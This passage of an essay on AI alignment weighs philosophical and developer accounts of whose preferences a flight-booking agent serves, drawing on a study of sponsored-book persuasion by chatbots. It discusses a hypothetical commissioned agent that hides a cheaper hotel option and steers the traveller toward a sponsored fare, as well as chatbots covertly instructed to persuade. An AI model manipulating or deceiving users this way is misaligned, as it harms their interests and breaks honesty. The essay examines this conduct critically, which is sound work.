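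Task goals differ from political opinions, and a booking agent faces different conditions. The traveller opened the conversation to buy a flight, so the agent doesn't have to wait for someone to mention flights. The traveller is also about to act, so a temporary change of mind is enough to sell a ticket. But people have been in airports before and can compare fares, which should make it harder to persuade them of some claims about flights than of claims about a policy nobody has tried. We can't tell from either the 1-point or the 21-point result how far an agent could move *w*.

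### A bookseller with a sponsor

The closest test of the commissioned agent is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 frequent readers choose an eBook from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot.

| How the seller promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at identifying them |
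|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone made little difference, so the effect came mostly from what the chatbot wrote. The labels didn't reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount. A booking agent that discloses its commission is more honest, but it may sell almost as many tickets as one that doesn't.

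People could then keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In each group that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book at first. After the reveal, the share keeping it fell by about five percentage points, so roughly six out of seven of those who had kept the book kept it again.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, and it may be. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others, and someone steered to one hadn't necessarily lost anything. Most people in every group preferred the dollar anyway. A traveller who learns that the agent cost them $200 by hiding a hotel has more reason to change their mind.

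The result also shows the weakness of testing an agent's influence by telling people about it and asking whether they still agree. They answer with preferences that the influence has already changed. The test can catch changes that people reject when they find out, but passing it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same thing without the influence.

### Serving a better-informed traveller

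An old answer in philosophy and economics is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought clearly. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition".

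This works well for two of the conversations. A fully informed traveller knows that the lounge closes, so the change to $60 counts. They also know about the hotel, so the agent should book A and a room, whatever the traveller says after the sales pitch.

The vivid description is a harder case. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it survives repeated exposure to the relevant facts, presented as vividly as possible. On that view, the floor polisher helped the traveller see clearly. But the agent would also have to make the $500 vivid, perhaps by describing the dinners in Washington it would buy.

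The main objection is that there may be no single informed preference to find. The traveller might settle on $60 if they picture the bench first and $30 if they picture the dinners first. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper version of this problem, arguing that some experiences change people so much that nobody could fully appreciate, from one point of view, all the lives open to them. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any "privileged" preference, since someone must first decide which preference to privilege.

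A defender can reply that the ideal can be useful without giving a single answer. If every well-informed version of the traveller would book the hotel, the agent should at least mention it. This seems right and covers many ordinary cases of deception. It doesn't help with a traveller whose informed answers range from $30 to $60, because the break-even point of about $42 falls within that range.

### Keeping both flights available

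Sugden rejects the search for a true preference. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioural economists tend to picture each person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that correcting the person's errors would reveal that agent's coherent preferences. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the inner agent exists. Someone might take cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. They may have all the facts and reason correctly, and still want different things on the two occasions.

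In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden concludes that economists should value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. People don't have to be consistent to benefit from more options. This suggests that the booking agent should show both flights with their full prices and prefer tickets the traveller can change. The agent could also hold the $900 fare overnight if the airline allows it. Then the traveller at $20 and the traveller at $60 can both get the flight they want, without the agent having to decide which one is real.

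The obvious objection to Sugden's view is that a persuader can leave every option open. Salvi and colleagues' readers could browse a large catalogue, yet most of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book. A defender can reply that people don't have an option they can't see or compare, so an agent that hides the hotel has reduced the traveller's opportunities. That reply covers concealment, but Sugden's view still seems to allow a persuasive description of a visible option.

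Another difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer options. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. Sugden doubts that people want to bind themselves as often as behavioural economists suppose, and he thinks a responsible person treats all their choices as their own, even the inconsistent ones. On this view, the assistant should order the food. That is a respectable answer, but it means the assistant can't refuse Alice's later requests as she originally asked.

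### What a good travel agent would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than serve the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It also proposes that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

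A travel agent's standards might require it to mention very long layovers, disclose commissions and ask before spending more than the customer expected. The agent could follow them all without knowing the traveller's "true" *w*. The standards would also rule out the third conversation, because good travel agents don't hide hotels from their customers.

The main objection is that norms don't settle which option the agent should buy. After disclosing everything, the agent must still buy A or B, and "act like a good travel agent" doesn't determine how much an hour is worth. Existing norms may also favour whoever had the most power when those norms developed. Human travel agents have long taken commissions from airlines, and passengers had little say in it.

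The reply to the first part is that a norm can specify who decides. If the rule is that customers make the final choice after hearing the relevant facts, the agent in the first conversation buys B because the traveller asked for it. The traveller's preference still matters, but the agent no longer has to define success by it.

As for power, the proposal is to use standards that everyone affected has agreed to, which may differ from today's. Reaching such agreements for every new kind of task would take a lot of time and effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that when time or information is short, systems use less demanding approximations of what the parties would agree to. An agent might follow a simple disclosure rule for routine bookings and deliberate more carefully about unusual cases. This is more practical, but the agent then relies on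 its own estimate of an agreement nobody has made. Airlines and passengers could reasonably dispute that estimate.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research on constructed preferences that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should regulate that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The idea resembles the "building code" for survey questions, extended to a relationship that may last for years.

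They describe preferences as having layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to general values. Their model also has separate variables for what a person believes and what they prefer, which Carroll and colleagues combine in θ. It can therefore represent learning that the lounge is closed as a change in the traveller's beliefs but not in the wish to sleep. Another variable describes how the system presents information, such as whether the traveller sees the fare or the bench first.

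The system tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole sequence of interactions, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit applies to conflict between the layers. If D measures how strongly the layers disagree at each step, the system must satisfy

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ is at most 1 and can give less weight to later conflict, and ε is the amount of conflict the designers allow. An agent that keeps tempting the traveller with bargains that leave them exhausted at meetings would eventually exceed the limit, because it satisfies their wish to save money at the expense of their commitment to their job.

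Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, caps the person's dissatisfaction with the whole sequence, judged by their preferences at the end. This seems vulnerable to the problem with final preferences. The commissioned agent leaves the traveller with a *w* of $60, and at that value the traveller is happy with B if they never hear about the hotel, so the agent passes.

Besides that limit, Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop on sound evidence and within bounds on manipulation. Hiding the hotel should violate both requirements. But then these two requirements, more than the first limit, are what rule it out, and someone has to define manipulation, which is roughly the question the three conversations began with.

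A broader objection is that this lets developers manage people's characters. Somebody has to choose ε and estimate "true" well-being, which Kanwal and Tran define to include objective aspects of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. A company might decide that its users would flourish with fewer cheap flights. The reply is that companies already shape preferences through their designs, whether or not anyone measures the influence. That is a good argument for measuring the influence and publishing the results, but a weaker one for letting a system optimise someone's well-being. Kanwal and Tran offer their mathematics only as a sketch, so nobody knows yet how a system built on it would behave.

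### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have to act before philosophers agree, and two of the largest have published rules on the subject. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the document around five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

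The Spec also warns against going too far beyond instructions. OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat predicted regret as a decision the user has already made.

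This comes close to rejecting idealised preferences as something for the model to act on, but keeps them as a reason to speak up. A booking agent that followed the Spec would tell the traveller about the closed lounge before buying flight A, because they might regret buying it without knowing. If the traveller still wanted A, the agent would buy it, even if it was confident that they would wish for B at four in the morning.

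Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider people's deeper goals and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. In the flight example, those would include arriving fit for the meeting and not wasting money. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not to assume too much about what they "really" want.

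The documents differ more in method than in their likely answer about the flight. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check. Judgment may work better in cases that no rule covers, but it is harder to predict.

The passage about the angry email deals with a change of mind that hasn't happened yet. It is less helpful once the agent's words have moved *w* from $20 to $60, because the latest instruction, "buy B", is then partly the agent's work. Anthropic has a useful test for this situation, which is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't, something has probably gone wrong.

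The agent in the first conversation could pass that test by saying, "You asked for the cheapest flight, and you changed your mind when I told you the lounge closes at ten. Shall I buy B for $500 more?" The agent in the second conversation would also have to say that it had dwelt on the floor polisher, which might make the traveller reconsider. The commissioned agent would have to mention the airline's payment and the $60 hotel.
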